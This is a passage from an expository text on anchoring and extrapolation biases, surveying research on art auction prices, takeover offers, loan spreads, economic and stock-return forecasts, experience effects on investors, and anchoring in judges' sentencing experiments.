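| Painting | Prediction at last sale | Last price | Price today if λ = 0 | Price today if λ = 0.71 |
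|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last sold in a boom | 130,000 | 130,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Last sold in a slump | 80,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 |
| Last sold in a slump, with hidden quality | 80,000 | 104,000 | 107,000 | 110,000 |

The first two paintings are equally good, since each sold for exactly the price predicted from its features, but one now sells for 35,000 pounds more. The third sold for 30 per cent more than predicted during a slump, so bidders are right to pay extra for it today even if they aren't anchoring.

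The estimate of 0.71 comes from only 76 repeat sales, with a standard error of 0.13. It was 0.85 for paintings resold within three and a half years, and 0.63 when Beggs and Graddy included paintings that failed to sell, at an assumed price of 80 per cent of the auctioneer's low estimate. For contemporary works, the estimate was 0.12 for all 34 repeat sales (not significant), 0.50 for the 22 resold within three and a half years, and 0.18 with unsold works included. Auctioneers' published presale low estimates depended on the last price to a similar degree, or more strongly for contemporary art.

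A painting's previous sale price did not affect whether it sold. If only sellers were anchored, those who had bought in a boom would refuse to lower their secret minimum price, and more of their paintings would go unsold. Beggs and Graddy therefore attribute the anchoring to bidders and think auctioneers and sellers either share it or allow for it. They did not find that sellers resisted losses more than they welcomed gains.

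This design largely rules out hidden quality, a convincing alternative explanation in most markets, because a painting seldom changes between two sales three years apart. An error in the predictions is harder to rule out. In some half-years the auction houses sold unusually fine works, and the index then overstated the general level of prices, so a painting sold in such a half-year would fall short of its predicted price. Because most last prices were lower than current ones in the rising market of the 1980s, the painting would seem to have stayed close to its last price even if no bidder had looked it up. Beggs and Graddy acknowledge that their half-year figures pick up some of this hidden quality. Their results barely changed when they used fewer features to predict prices, but that check does not remove errors in the half-year figures.

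In another check, they allowed each artist's popularity to change from year to year and adjusted the last price for the rise in the market since that sale. They found no significant anchoring, and cautiously took this as a sign that bidders anchor on the amount actually paid, not on its equivalent in today's market.

*Anchoring or Loss Aversion?*, a later study of many more sales by Graddy, Loewenstein and colleagues, supports the original result. It again found that anchoring mattered more for works that came back to auction quickly. It also found loss aversion, which the smaller samples had not shown. This effect was stronger the longer an owner had held the painting. Investors did not seem able to profit from either bias.

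### Takeover bids and bank loans

A company that wants to buy another has to offer the target's shareholders more than the current share price, and there is no formula for how much more. Malcolm Baker, Xin Pan and Jeffrey Wurgler (2012) found that offers tend towards the target's 52-week high, the highest price its shares reached in the past year. For example, an offer of 40 dollars for shares trading at 30 is a premium of a third whether they peaked at 40 or at 34, but it would look more generous in the second case.

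A recent peak could be evidence of value. If investors thought the company was worth 40 dollars nine months ago, it may be worth that to a buyer with better managers. This would explain why offers rise with the peak, but not why the chance of success jumps once an offer exceeds it, as Baker and his co-authors found. A company's value does not change abruptly between 39.90 and 40.10 dollars, so the jump suggests that the target's side treats the peak as the line between gain and loss. The bidder's shareholders also reacted worse when the peak had pulled the offer up, which they would have little reason to do if the peak signalled hidden value.

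The design gives weaker evidence about who is biased. A bidder who knows that shareholders will hold out for the old peak is sensible to offer it, just as an auctioneer who expects anchored bidders is sensible to publish an estimate near the last price. The jump can also occur without anyone misjudging the company's value, because shareholders who dislike selling below a remembered price may know that it is out of date. In that case, the peak is a reference point for measuring losses, and an anchor only in a loose sense.

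Bank loans resemble the paintings more closely, because the same company borrows repeatedly while market rates change. The credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays over a benchmark rate, should depend on the borrower's present risk and present market conditions. Casey Dougal, Joseph Engelberg and colleagues (2015) found that it also depends on the level of market spreads when the company last borrowed. The company pays more than its current condition justifies if market spreads have fallen since then, and less if they have risen.

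Suppose two companies are equally risky today, and lenders generally charge such borrowers 1.5 percentage points over the benchmark. One last borrowed when the going spread was 1 point, and the other when it was 2.5. Anchored negotiators would give the first a better rate. If both companies paid the normal spread for their risk last time, banks' knowing more about a borrower than its credit rating shows can't explain the difference. As with paintings, the comparison relies on market-wide movements unrelated to either company.

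Banks and borrowers might, however, have a good reason to keep spreads steady. A bank could in effect insure its regular customers by charging them less than the market when credit is expensive and more when it is cheap, which would produce the same pattern in the records as anchoring. This insurance should disappear when a company moves to a new lender, who has made no such promise, whereas the company's finance director could still remember the old spread and anchor to it. Dougal and colleagues weighed several explanations of the pattern and judged anchoring to past terms the most plausible. Because they reached this conclusion by elimination, its strength depends on whether they considered all the plausible alternatives.

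### Forecasts of economic data

Before governments and business groups publish monthly figures such as retail sales, survey companies ask economists to predict them. Investors react to the surprise, the difference between the published figure and the average, or consensus, forecast. Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, tested whether consensus forecasts stay too close to the previous months' figures.

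Some weight on recent figures is correct. Monthly data jump about, and an economist who ignored the usual level would make large errors. The test therefore starts from the best possible estimate, which already gives the past its proper weight, and asks whether forecasters mix in more of it:

forecast = w × best estimate + (1 − w) × recent average

Nobody can observe the best estimate, but the equation allows researchers to do without it. Solving for it gives best estimate = (forecast − (1 − w) × recent average) / w. The difference between the best estimate and the forecast is then:

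best estimate − forecast = ((1 − w) / w) × (forecast − recent average)

The published figure equals the best estimate plus an error that nobody could have foreseen. The surprise is therefore:

surprise = γ × (forecast − recent average) + unforeseeable error, where γ = (1 − w) / w

All the terms except the error are on record. If forecasters are unbiased, w is 1, γ is 0, and the surprise is unrelated to the forecast's distance from the recent average. If they anchor, γ is positive, and the published figure tends to be further from the average than the forecast was, in the same direction. Suppose retail sales have grown by 0.2 per cent a month on average and the best estimate for this month is 1.0 per cent. Forecasters who put a quarter of the weight on the average will predict 0.8 per cent. Here γ is 0.25 / 0.75, or a third, and the forecast is 0.6 points above the average, so an observer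 can expect the published figure to beat the forecast by 0.2 points.

Campbell and Sharpe applied the test to surveys of expert forecasts from 1990 to 2006 and found significant bias towards previous months' figures across a broad range of economic releases. In some cases the predictable part of the error was large. Bond traders seem to have known about the bias, because yields responded to the unpredictable part of each surprise but not to the part that anchoring explained. In the retail example, a published figure 0.2 points above the consensus would not have moved the bond market.

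Hess and Orbe (2013), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, argue that forecasters' apparent bias towards past figures is a statistical artefact. If the bias were real, moving each forecast away from the recent average by γ times its distance from that average would make it more accurate, where γ is the coefficient estimated in the test for bias. Hess and Orbe found that this correction did not improve forecasts, even though the estimates of γ were highly significant. A correction always fits the months used to estimate it, so it has to be tested on other months.

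They argue that the test misleads when analysts use more information than it includes, which is only the forecast and the past values of one series. An economist predicting retail sales also knows what car makers and credit-card companies have already reported, and uses that information to depart from the recent average. A significant γ may then reflect how analysts use this extra information, rather than any anchoring on old figures.

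A consensus forecast's distance from the recent average can predict its error even when every forecaster uses all the information available to them. This would not happen with a single such forecaster over a long record, but an average of efficient forecasts need not be efficient. Suppose each of 50 economists has a private estimate of how far retail sales will depart from the recent average, and the noise in each estimate has the same variance as the departures themselves. Each economist should then forecast half the departure that their estimate suggests. If sales are going to come in 0.8 points above the average, the private estimates will average about 0.8, because their errors cancel out, but each economist will have halved their own. The consensus will be about 0.4 points above the average, and the surprise will be about 0.4. The test will give a γ of 1, which implies that forecasters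 put half the weight on the old figures, although none of them has made a mistake.

This example shows how the test can find anchoring among careful people. It doesn't account for everything Hess and Orbe found, because in the example the correction would improve the consensus. It fits the bond market's behaviour, since traders acting on their own private estimates could together push yields to where the combined information points before the figure comes out. If γ were a pure artefact, traders would have no reason to ignore the part of the surprise that it predicts. The bond evidence therefore suggests that the consensus is predictably too cautious, but it doesn't show whether individual economists are anchored. Testing each economist's forecasts separately would distinguish individual anchoring from an effect of averaging, because averaging can't affect a single person's errors.

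Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015), in *Exceeding Expectations*, also found that past announcements predict errors in economic forecasts, and that the forecasts tended to be too low. But in their data, stock traders did not correct for the bias. If that is right, they treated as news a rise that bond traders had already expected, and the same bias in the consensus forecasts affected share prices but not bond prices.

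## Investors and recent returns

Economists who forecast monthly figures such as retail sales seem to stay too close to previous values. Investors who forecast the stock market more often give the latest returns too much weight. They expect high returns after a good year for shares and low returns after a bad one. This is called extrapolation, and it is a bias only to the extent that it goes beyond what the data warrant.

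### What investors expect after a rise

Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six US surveys that together cover 1963 to 2011. The respondents were private investors, consumers and the finance chiefs of large companies, and one series classified the advice in investment newsletters. Expectations in most of the surveys rose and fell together, and in five of the six they were higher after the market had done well over the past 12 months. In the sixth, Robert Shiller's survey of wealthy individuals, expectations instead followed prices relative to dividends.

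In the Gallup poll of private investors, the expected return for the coming year ranged from 3.9 per cent in February 2009, near the bottom of a crash, to 14.3 per cent in January 2000, near the top of the boom in internet shares. A 20 per cent rise in the market over the past year went with an expected return about 1.8 points higher. Investors therefore expected only a small part of the rise to repeat.

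Greenwood and Shleifer estimated how far back people look by assuming that the weight on a quarter's return shrinks by a constant factor with each quarter that passes. The factor averaged 0.56 across the surveys, so after four quarters a return has 0.56⁴, or about 10 per cent, of the weight of the latest one. The updating rule with a constant weight w produces the same pattern, and a factor of 0.56 corresponds to a w of 0.44 per quarter. The factor was higher in the Gallup poll, at 0.77, so a return kept about 35 per cent of its weight after a year.

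People seem to act on these expectations, since the Gallup figures had a correlation of 0.69 with the flow of money into US equity funds. But the expectations predicted returns poorly. Each extra percentage point of expected return in the Gallup poll went with actual returns about 2 points lower over the next year and 7.5 points lower over the next three. The one-year figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is reliably below the +1 that accurate expectations would give. The three-year figure is statistically strong, though the poll covers only about 15 years, or at most five separate three-year periods.

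Some economists distrust such surveys. John Cochrane has argued that the answers are sensitive to language, and that people may report expectations already adjusted for risk. Greenwood and Shleifer reply that if investors fully made this adjustment, they would all give the interest rate on safe assets as their expected return, and they don't. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) also found that the answers do not fit the risk-adjustment explanation.

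If many investors buy after a rise, someone has to sell to them, and Greenwood and Shleifer suggest that companies do some of the selling. The number of firms listing their shares for the first time had a correlation of 0.60 with investors' expectations in Gallup surveys, which is consistent with firms issuing shares when investors are most eager for them.

### A lifetime of returns

The surveys measure investors' average expectations at a given moment, so they don't show whether a person who has lived through a crash differs from one who has only read about it. Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies* (2011) examines this by comparing Americans of different ages in the same year, using surveys of household finances from the 1960s to 2007.

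For each household, they calculated an experienced return, which is a weighted average of the stock market's yearly returns after inflation since the head of the household was born. The weight on the return from k years ago is:

weight = (age − k)^λ / (1^λ + 2^λ + … + (age − 1)^λ)

The parameter λ sets the relative weight of early and recent years. At λ = 0, every year since birth counts equally. A positive λ gives more weight to recent years (recency), and a negative λ gives more to early ones (primacy). Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ together with the strength of the link between experienced returns and risk-taking, rather than choosing it in advance. The estimate was positive for every measure of risk-taking they used.

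Setting λ to 1 simplifies the calculation and gives weights within 0.1 points of those reported for one example. The latest return then gets a weight of 2 divided by the person's age.

| Return from | Weight for a 30-year-old (λ = 1) | Weight for a 60-year-old (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 10 years ago | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| 20 years ago | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 40 years ago | not yet born | 1.1% |
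| Any year, if all counted equally | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The 30-year-old and the 60-year-old both give the latest year about twice the weight it would have if all years counted equally, but a crash lowers the younger person's experienced return twice as much because it is averaged with fewer other years. In 2008 the US market lost about 36 per cent after inflation, 44 points below its long-run average gain of 8.2 per cent. With these weights, that shortfall lowers the experienced return by about 3 points at age 30 and 1.5 at age 60. Malmendier and Nagel's estimates imply that the share of 30-year-olds who own stocks should then fall by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20 per cent, and the share of 60-year-olds by about 3. The calculation holds everything else constant, including share prices, which would react if many people sold.

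The effect fades slowly. For someone who was 30 in 2009, the 2008 return has a weight of 6.7 per cent at that age, 3.8 per cent at 40 and 1.7 per cent at 60.

Malmendier and Nagel compared people of different ages in the same year, so anything that affected all ages alike, such as the general mood or the level of share prices, cannot explain the differences. They also controlled for age itself, wealth and income. The pattern appears in the raw data too. Older Americans in the early 1960s remembered the Depression, and they were less likely to hold stocks, relative to the young, than older Americans in the early 1980s, when the young had known mostly poor returns.

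Good stock returns went with more stock holding but not more bond holding, and the reverse was true of good bond returns. This is evidence against the most obvious rival explanation, that people who lived through good markets may be richer and so more willing to take risks, because extra wealth should have raised both holdings. According to the abstract of *Depression Babies*, people who had experienced poor returns were also more pessimistic about future ones, so at least part of the effect probably works through beliefs and not only through a dislike of risk.

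Ampudia and Ehrmann (2015), in *Macroeconomic Experiences and Risk Taking of Euro Area Households*, found the same link among households in the euro area, with somewhat less weight on distant years. Malmendier (2021) reviews this research in *Experience Effects in Finance* and notes that experts are affected too. For example, members of the committee that sets US interest rates tilt their inflation forecasts towards the inflation they have lived through.

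Surveys show a return losing most of its weight within a year, while comparisons between age groups show a memory that lasts for decades. These findings are mostly compatible because the two methods detect different things. Comparing age groups within the same year removes whatever all ages share, including any strong reaction to the last 12 months that everybody has. The surveys average over ages and so hide the differences between them. Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) make the related point that theories of share prices in which everyone gives the same excess weight to the last year or two miss how a shock can change investment and spending for decades.

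### Finance professionals and their first year at work

Professional forecasters have access to the market's whole history, so when they were born or hired should not affect their forecasts. Christoffersen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experience Effects on Wall Street vs. Main Street*, tested this with a monthly survey that asks German economists, analysts and financial advisers where the DAX, the main German share index, will stand in six months. The data cover 330 professionals over 178 months, from 2003 to 2017, and the average participant answered 71 times.

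The researchers calculated two experienced returns for each person. One started from the person's first year in the finance industry. The other, which they call the private context, started from age 23, the age that best fitted the forecasts. They then compared each professional's forecasts with the same person's forecasts at other times, after removing everything that all participants had in common in a given month.

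Both private and professional experience predicted forecasts. When the return experienced since the start of the career was 1 point lower, the expected return was about 1 point lower. When the return in private experience was 1 point lower, the expected return was about a quarter of a point lower in the simpler of the two models and about half a point lower in the other. Recent years counted most in private experience, as they did among US households, while the earliest years counted most in professional experience, with a λ of about −0.77.

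Christoffersen and colleagues express the result as the weight that the first year at work keeps as a career goes on.

| Years in the industry | Estimated weight on the first year | Weight if all years counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 21 (the median) | 28% | 5% |
| 55 | 20% | 2% |

About half of these professionals had a first year in which the market rose or fell by more than 20 per cent. According to the estimates, most of them would retire before the resulting optimism or pessimism had worn off completely.

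The professionals were probably wrong to rely on the returns they had experienced during their careers. On average, higher experienced returns did not predict higher returns over the following six months, and in the later years of the data they predicted lower ones. Pessimistic forecasters did not seem to be leaving the survey or the industry, so their departure probably did not distort the comparison.

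The evidence for a contrast between private and professional life is weaker than the evidence for a link between experience and forecasts. The greater weight on recent private experience is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and with a more flexible weighting formula the private weights can't be distinguished from equal ones. The two periods also overlap almost completely for many participants, since the private one starts at age 23 and the average career started at 24. Christoffersen and colleagues estimated the two patterns in separate regressions, each of which explains 38 per cent of the variation in forecasts. The same forecasts therefore fit two accounts with opposite weights, and only the people who entered finance unusually early or late can help to distinguish between them.

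The effect was strongest when the researchers counted from the actual first year of the career, nearly as strong from one year earlier, and no longer significant from two years earlier. This gives some support to the idea that entering the industry matters.

### An experiment with forecasts and feedback

Christoffersen and colleagues recruited 741 US investors online and showed each one ten successive values of a risky asset. The ten returns were independent random draws with an average of 11 per cent, so their order carried no information. The participants then divided money between the asset and cash.

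The groups differed in their task while watching. One group of 233 forecast each value before seeing it and was paid for accuracy. A second group of 242 predicted the average forecast of the other participants. The remaining 266 only had to recall the value before the latest one, much as an attentive newspaper reader might follow the market.

Participants who forecast values gave the first five returns 68 per cent of the weight in their final investment decision and the last five 32 per cent. The last return received about 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under equal weighting. The other two groups weighted the returns about equally. Recall alone did not produce the recency seen in the professionals' private experience, so the experiment reproduces only one side of the contrast.

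The fitted formula has one parameter that compares the weight on early and late returns, and another that compares the weight on the middle returns with that on both ends. Among those who forecast values, the first parameter did not differ reliably from the value for equal weighting, and the second differed only at the 10 per cent level. The neglect of the last two returns is well established, but the special influence of the first ones is not.

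The result is surprising because answering step by step produced recency in the experiments on auditors and mock jurors. Ten returns may be a long enough series for new items to lose their effect, as the belief-adjustment model allows. Christoffersen and colleagues propose another reason. Returns that participants had forecast badly, whether too high or too low, counted less in the final decision than returns they had forecast well. This resembles reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked without trying to understand the process behind it. Someone whose early forecasts did reasonably well may settle on a view of the asset and give later surprises less weight. Kieren and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with participants giving too much weight to a price fall that broke a run of rises. But those participants had to judge whether a share was good or bad after each price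 change, and had no forecast of their own to defend.

Participants in the recall group gave more weight to the returns they looked at longest and to the most extreme returns. Neither looking time nor extremeness reliably influenced participants who forecast values.

### What investors remember

All these studies infer experienced returns from what the market did during a person's life, without measuring what the person remembered of it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, surveyed more than 17,000 Chinese retail investors about what they remembered, and matched over a quarter of the main sample with records of those investors' trades.

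The survey began by asking investors for the first market episode that came to mind and the return during it. It later asked for their own returns over periods ranging from the previous day to the past five years. Their memories were informative but imprecise, with a correlation of 0.53 between the recalled and actual returns of an episode. Investors mostly named recent or dramatic episodes, such as the Chinese crash of 2015. An old crash can therefore matter more than a later quiet year, and a formula based only on elapsed time cannot capture this.

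When the market rose on the day of the survey, investors were also more likely to think of past booms, and they recalled their own results as better than on other days, even after the researchers controlled for actual performance. Because investors don't control the market's daily movements, this is good evidence that present prices change what they recall. But the survey ran in three waves over six weeks, so it covers only a few market days.

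Jiang and colleagues explain extrapolation with a model of such cued recall. Suppose an investor's past returns average µ. With probability θ the investor correctly recalls the return in question. Otherwise a return comes to mind that resembles the latest one, and α measures how strongly the latest return steers the search. The investor then averages what came to mind and expects:

expected return = µ + α × (1 − θ) × (latest return − µ)

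This is the updating rule with w = α × (1 − θ). An investor whose monthly returns have averaged 1 per cent, who recalls correctly 60 per cent of the time and whose α is 0.5 has a w of 0.2. This investor expects 3 per cent after a month of 11 per cent, and −1 per cent after a month of −9 per cent. An investor with a perfect memory would expect 1 per cent in both cases. In this model, people overweight the latest return because it determines which older returns they recall, even if they don't otherwise favour new information.

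The survey answers fit this. Investors at the 75th percentile of recalled return for the past month expected returns 0.7 percentage points higher for the next month, and 1.8 points higher for the next year, than investors at the 25th percentile. Recalled returns predicted expectations better than the returns in the trading records did. Recent returns predicted expectations much less well once Jiang and colleagues controlled for what people recalled, as one would expect if recent returns affected expectations through memory. More optimistic investors bought more shares soon after the survey.

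The evidence is limited because Jiang and colleagues could not assign memories to investors, and feeling confident may itself lead an investor to recall better results. They examined several other explanations, including wishful thinking and anchoring on the answer to an earlier question, and still prefer memory.

### When individuals overreact and the average underreacts

One widely used test of whether forecasters react too much or too little looks at how they revise their forecasts. A forecaster predicts next year's inflation in spring and again in summer. The difference is the revision, and the later outcome shows the error of the summer forecast. The test is a regression:

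outcome − new forecast = constant + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

Forecasters know their own revisions, so if they use information properly, a revision can't predict the remaining error, and b is zero. If b is positive, the outcome tends to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the forecaster revised too little; if b is negative, the forecaster revised too much. This test compares the forecast with an earlier forecast, whereas the test for anchoring in monthly economic data compares it with earlier outcomes.

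Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko applied the test in 2015 to the average forecast of many professionals and found underreaction. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer applied it in 2020 to individual forecasters and found that they mostly overreact. Both findings can be true of the same people at the same time.

In the earlier example of 50 economists forecasting retail sales, each was right to move halfway to a private clue, but their average was still too cautious. Suppose instead that each overreacts and moves 0.7 of the way from an old forecast of zero to the clue, and that the outcome will be 1. A forecaster whose clue is 2 goes to 1.4 and overshoots, while one whose clue is 0 stays at zero and misses the rise. Their average forecast is 0.7, still too low.

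In this setting the test gives b = (0.5 − w) / w for individuals and b = (1 − w) / w for the average of a large group, where w is the share of the distance that everyone moves.

| Share of the distance moved (w) | b for individuals | b for the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (too cautious) | +0.67 | +2.33 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | +1.00 |
| 0.7 (overreacting) | −0.29 | +0.43 |
| 1.0 (believing the clue entirely) | −0.50 | 0 |

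The signs in the third row match those in the data. The second row describes the careful economists, so underreaction in the average is weak evidence about the psychology of the individuals.

In the individual version of the test, careless rounding or a random slip in the new forecast raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount. This pushes b below zero even if the forecaster judges all the evidence correctly. In the example, slips with a tenth of the variance of the outcome would give a b of about −0.17 for forecasters who move exactly halfway. A small negative b is therefore weak evidence of overreaction, and a strongly negative one is better evidence.

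Laboratory forecasts avoid part of this problem, because the experimenter creates the series and knows the best forecast. Hassan Afrouzi and co-authors (2023) had participants predict a series of random numbers in which each value kept a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the average. Participants overreacted to the latest value, especially when that share was small and the latest value was therefore least useful. They acted as if the share were fairly large in every series. In demand forecasting experiments by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, participants also overreacted when conditions were stable.

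### Whether recent returns deserve the weight

An investor could defend extrapolation by saying that markets change, and recent figures do deserve extra weight when a situation isn't stable. How much depends on how fast the average return drifts compared with how much yearly returns scatter around it. If the drift is random, the best constant weight w in the updating rule satisfies:

w² / (1 − w) = (typical yearly drift / typical yearly scatter)²

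Twelve-month returns on the US market had a standard deviation of about 17 points between 1963 and 2011. If the true average drifts by about 1 point a year, the best weight on the latest return, w, is about 0.06, and a return 20 points better than expected should raise the forecast by 1.1 points. Investors surveyed by Gallup raised theirs by 1.8 points, which would be right if the average drifted by about 1.6 points a year. That drift is fast but not absurd, so the size of their reaction doesn't prove that they were biased.

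How quickly investors forgot older returns is harder to defend. An investor with a w of 0.09 keeps 91 per cent of the old belief each year, so the previous year's return should count almost as much as the latest. In the Gallup poll a return kept about 35 per cent of its weight after a year, and in the average survey about 10 per cent. People who forget this quickly act as if the market goes through good and bad spells that are short but last long enough to affect next year's returns. If such spells existed, high expectations would tend to precede high returns, but in Greenwood and Shleifer's data they preceded lower returns.

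Differences between generations are even harder to explain by a changing market, because a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old deciding today face the same market, and the 2008 crash is equally informative about its future for both. Private households might rely on their own memories because looking up the market's history takes effort. That explanation doesn't apply to the German professionals, whose forecasts still differed with the year they had started work.

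*Return Predictability, Expectations, and Investment* (Andries, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that replaces the changing market with simulated returns. In each round, participants saw a chart of an index's past returns, in which one return did not help to predict the next. They knew that the long-run average was 6.07 per cent and that the rounds were independent. The chart also showed a second variable, which helped to predict returns in some rounds but not in others, and participants had to judge which kind of round they were in.

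Participants extrapolated from the latest return when they thought the second variable was useless, about as strongly as people had in earlier laboratory studies such as the one by Afrouzi and co-authors. When they thought it was useful, the same participants based their forecasts on it and ignored the latest return. They had to infer from the chart that one return did not predict the next, so some may have believed that they had spotted a trend. That belief can be corrected, as in an experiment cited by Andries and colleagues, where German stockholders' expectations became more accurate after they saw a graph showing that past returns do not predict the next.

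People therefore seem to extrapolate partly because they lack a better guide to future returns. This may be why some professionals do the opposite. Dahlquist and Ibert (2024), whose work Andries and colleagues discuss, found that large asset managers expect higher returns when share prices are low relative to dividends, a measure that has predicted long-run returns in the past. Private investors could look up the same ratio, but the past year's return is more prominent in the news.

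## Judges and physicians in experiments and in records

Research on investors relies mostly on trades, prices and survey answers. In *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, Berthet (2022) reviewed research on four professions and found that studies of judges and physicians rely mainly on vignette experiments. But courts and hospitals keep detailed records, and a few researchers have searched them for the biases found in those experiments.

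### Sentencing after a random number

The psychologist Birte Englich and her colleagues wrote criminal cases with the help of legal experts and gave them to practising lawyers in Germany. Each file contained short versions of court materials, such as witness statements, expert opinions and passages from the penal code. Englich (2006) reports in *Blind or Biased?* that judges found the files realistic but disagreed widely about them. Their decisions ranged from acquittal to fifteen months in prison for one shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years for a rape case. With this much uncertainty, an anchor could easily influence a sentence.

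*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether a number with no legal meaning would change a criminal sentence. The effect sizes in the table come from *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021).

| Where the number came from | Participants | Low and high anchor | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
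| A journalist's question | 42 legal professionals | 1 and 3 years | 0.83 |
| A demand that the instructions described as random | 39 judges and prosecutors | 3 and 9 months | 0.71 |
| A throw of the dice | 52 junior lawyers | 3 and 9 months | 0.80 |

The second and third experiments used the case of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Participants read the file and the prosecutor's demand, said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence as the judge. In the dice experiment, they threw the dice themselves and wrote the result into the questionnaire as the demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give a three or a nine. Although 79 per cent of these participants said the demand was not relevant to their sentence, those who threw a nine gave an average of about 8 months, compared with about 5 months for those who threw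 a three. *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, from The Decision Lab, reports these averages but mislabels them as years in its chart. The rounded figures give an anchoring index of about 0.5.

The dice throwers were junior lawyers with their first experience of criminal courts, though some later accounts, including *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015), describe them as judges. The practising judges and prosecutors, who averaged thirteen years' experience, took part in the experiment in which participants were told the demand was random, and they anchored about as strongly as the junior lawyers.

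In an earlier experiment, the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered one of 12 months. That is an index of about 0.35, close to the 0.36 in the wheel experiment.

All these samples are small, so their significant results may well exaggerate the effect. There seems to be no direct replication of the dice experiment. The closest is a 2015 experiment by Andreas Glöckner and Englich herself, which compared relevant and irrelevant demands. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate effects of 1.49 for the relevant demands and 0.74 for the irrelevant ones, from 44 people each, but Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, describe the irrelevant demands as having had no effect.

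### Two demands instead of one

Imhoff and Nickolaus also object that the German experiments differ from a trial in ways that could inflate anchoring. Nobody in a courtroom asks the judge whether a heckler's suggestion is too high or too low, and in one of Englich's experiments the effect disappeared when that question was left out. Real judges also hear a demand from each side.

Imhoff and Nickolaus therefore gave 475 law students a fuller file on a manslaughter case, which included sentencing demands from both the prosecution and the defence but no comparison question. They preregistered the analysis and varied which side spoke first. The table gives the average sentences in months.

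| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Sentence when the prosecution spoke first | Sentence when the defence spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, sentences rose by 13 to 15 months, an index of about 0.3. When the defence asked for 48 months less, they fell by 17 to 18 months, an index of about 0.36. The order of the demands made no difference. Englich had suggested that defendants might be better off if their lawyers spoke before the prosecutor, but this experiment does not support that. The students could turn back to the first demand, which may have weakened any order effect, but judges also have both demands in their notes.

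Sentences varied much more when the two demands were far apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, and that possibly no student averaged the two. The same spread would appear if every student combined the demands but some gave more weight to the prosecution's and others to the defence's. In either case, a student who treats the two lawyers' demands as expert opinions about the right sentence is not obviously making a mistake.

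### The legal experiments together

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 effects from 29 legal experiments with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were lawyers, judges or law students. On average, groups that saw an anchor differed from groups that saw none by 0.58 standard deviations, and groups that saw a high anchor differed from groups that saw a low one by 0.91. The high-low difference is larger partly because it can combine an upward shift from the high anchor with a downward shift from the low one. Both differences are in the range of the 0.825 that *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports for anchoring in general.

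Legal professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople. The effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople in comparisons with a control group, and 0.84 and 0.94 in the other comparisons. Neither difference was statistically significant. Few of the experiments tested both groups on the same case, so the gap may be due to differences between the cases as much as differences between the groups.

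Publication bias probably inflates these averages. Bystranowski and colleagues looked for it with a method that assumes results should lie symmetrically around the average and adds estimates for small studies with weak effects that seem to be missing. The method added 14 effects to each group of studies, which lowered the averages from 0.58 to 0.40 and from 0.91 to 0.62. Like the corrections for anchoring in general, this one is uncertain because the effects vary so much between studies. The few unpublished results that the researchers obtained were not consistently smaller than the published ones.

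Longer case descriptions did not reliably reduce anchoring. In comparisons with a control group, the effect was 0.55 for descriptions of up to 1,000 words and 0.43 for longer ones, but in comparisons of high and low anchors, length made almost no difference. Irrelevant numbers had weaker effects than demands by one of the parties, but this difference was also not significant.

American judges have also anchored on numbers in invented civil cases. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than 75,000 dollars, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them rejected the motion, but they then awarded 882,000 dollars on average, while judges who had seen no motion awarded 1,249,000. The difference is 0.31 of the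 gap between 1,249,000 and 75,000 dollars.

Another experiment concerned a worker who had lost her job after complaining about racial insults. Administrative law judges awarded her a median of 6,250 dollars. When she mentioned a television court show in which a similar plaintiff had won 415,300 dollars, the median was 50,000 dollars. That is eight times as high, but the index is only 0.11 because the anchor was so far from what judges would otherwise have awarded. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that a judge could have taken the television award as a hint that the case was serious.

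### Real sentences and the amounts requested

In court records, awards and sentences closely follow the parties' requests. Englich cites two analyses of court files in which judges gave heavy weight to the prosecution's demand. A 1981 study of a Californian felony court found that judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence in over 80 per cent of cases. When setting compensation for the unlawful use of land, judges in Taiwan relied heavily on the amounts the litigants proposed.

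These patterns would exist even if judges never heard the prosecutors' requests. Suppose three burglars deserve 6, 12 and 24 months, and prosecutors always ask for a third more than they think is deserved, which makes 8, 16 and 32. A judge who doesn't hear the requests and decides every case correctly from the evidence will give 6, 12 and 24 months. A researcher who compares sentences with requests will find that each extra month requested goes with an extra 0.75 months in prison, and may report an anchoring index of 0.75 when the true index is zero.

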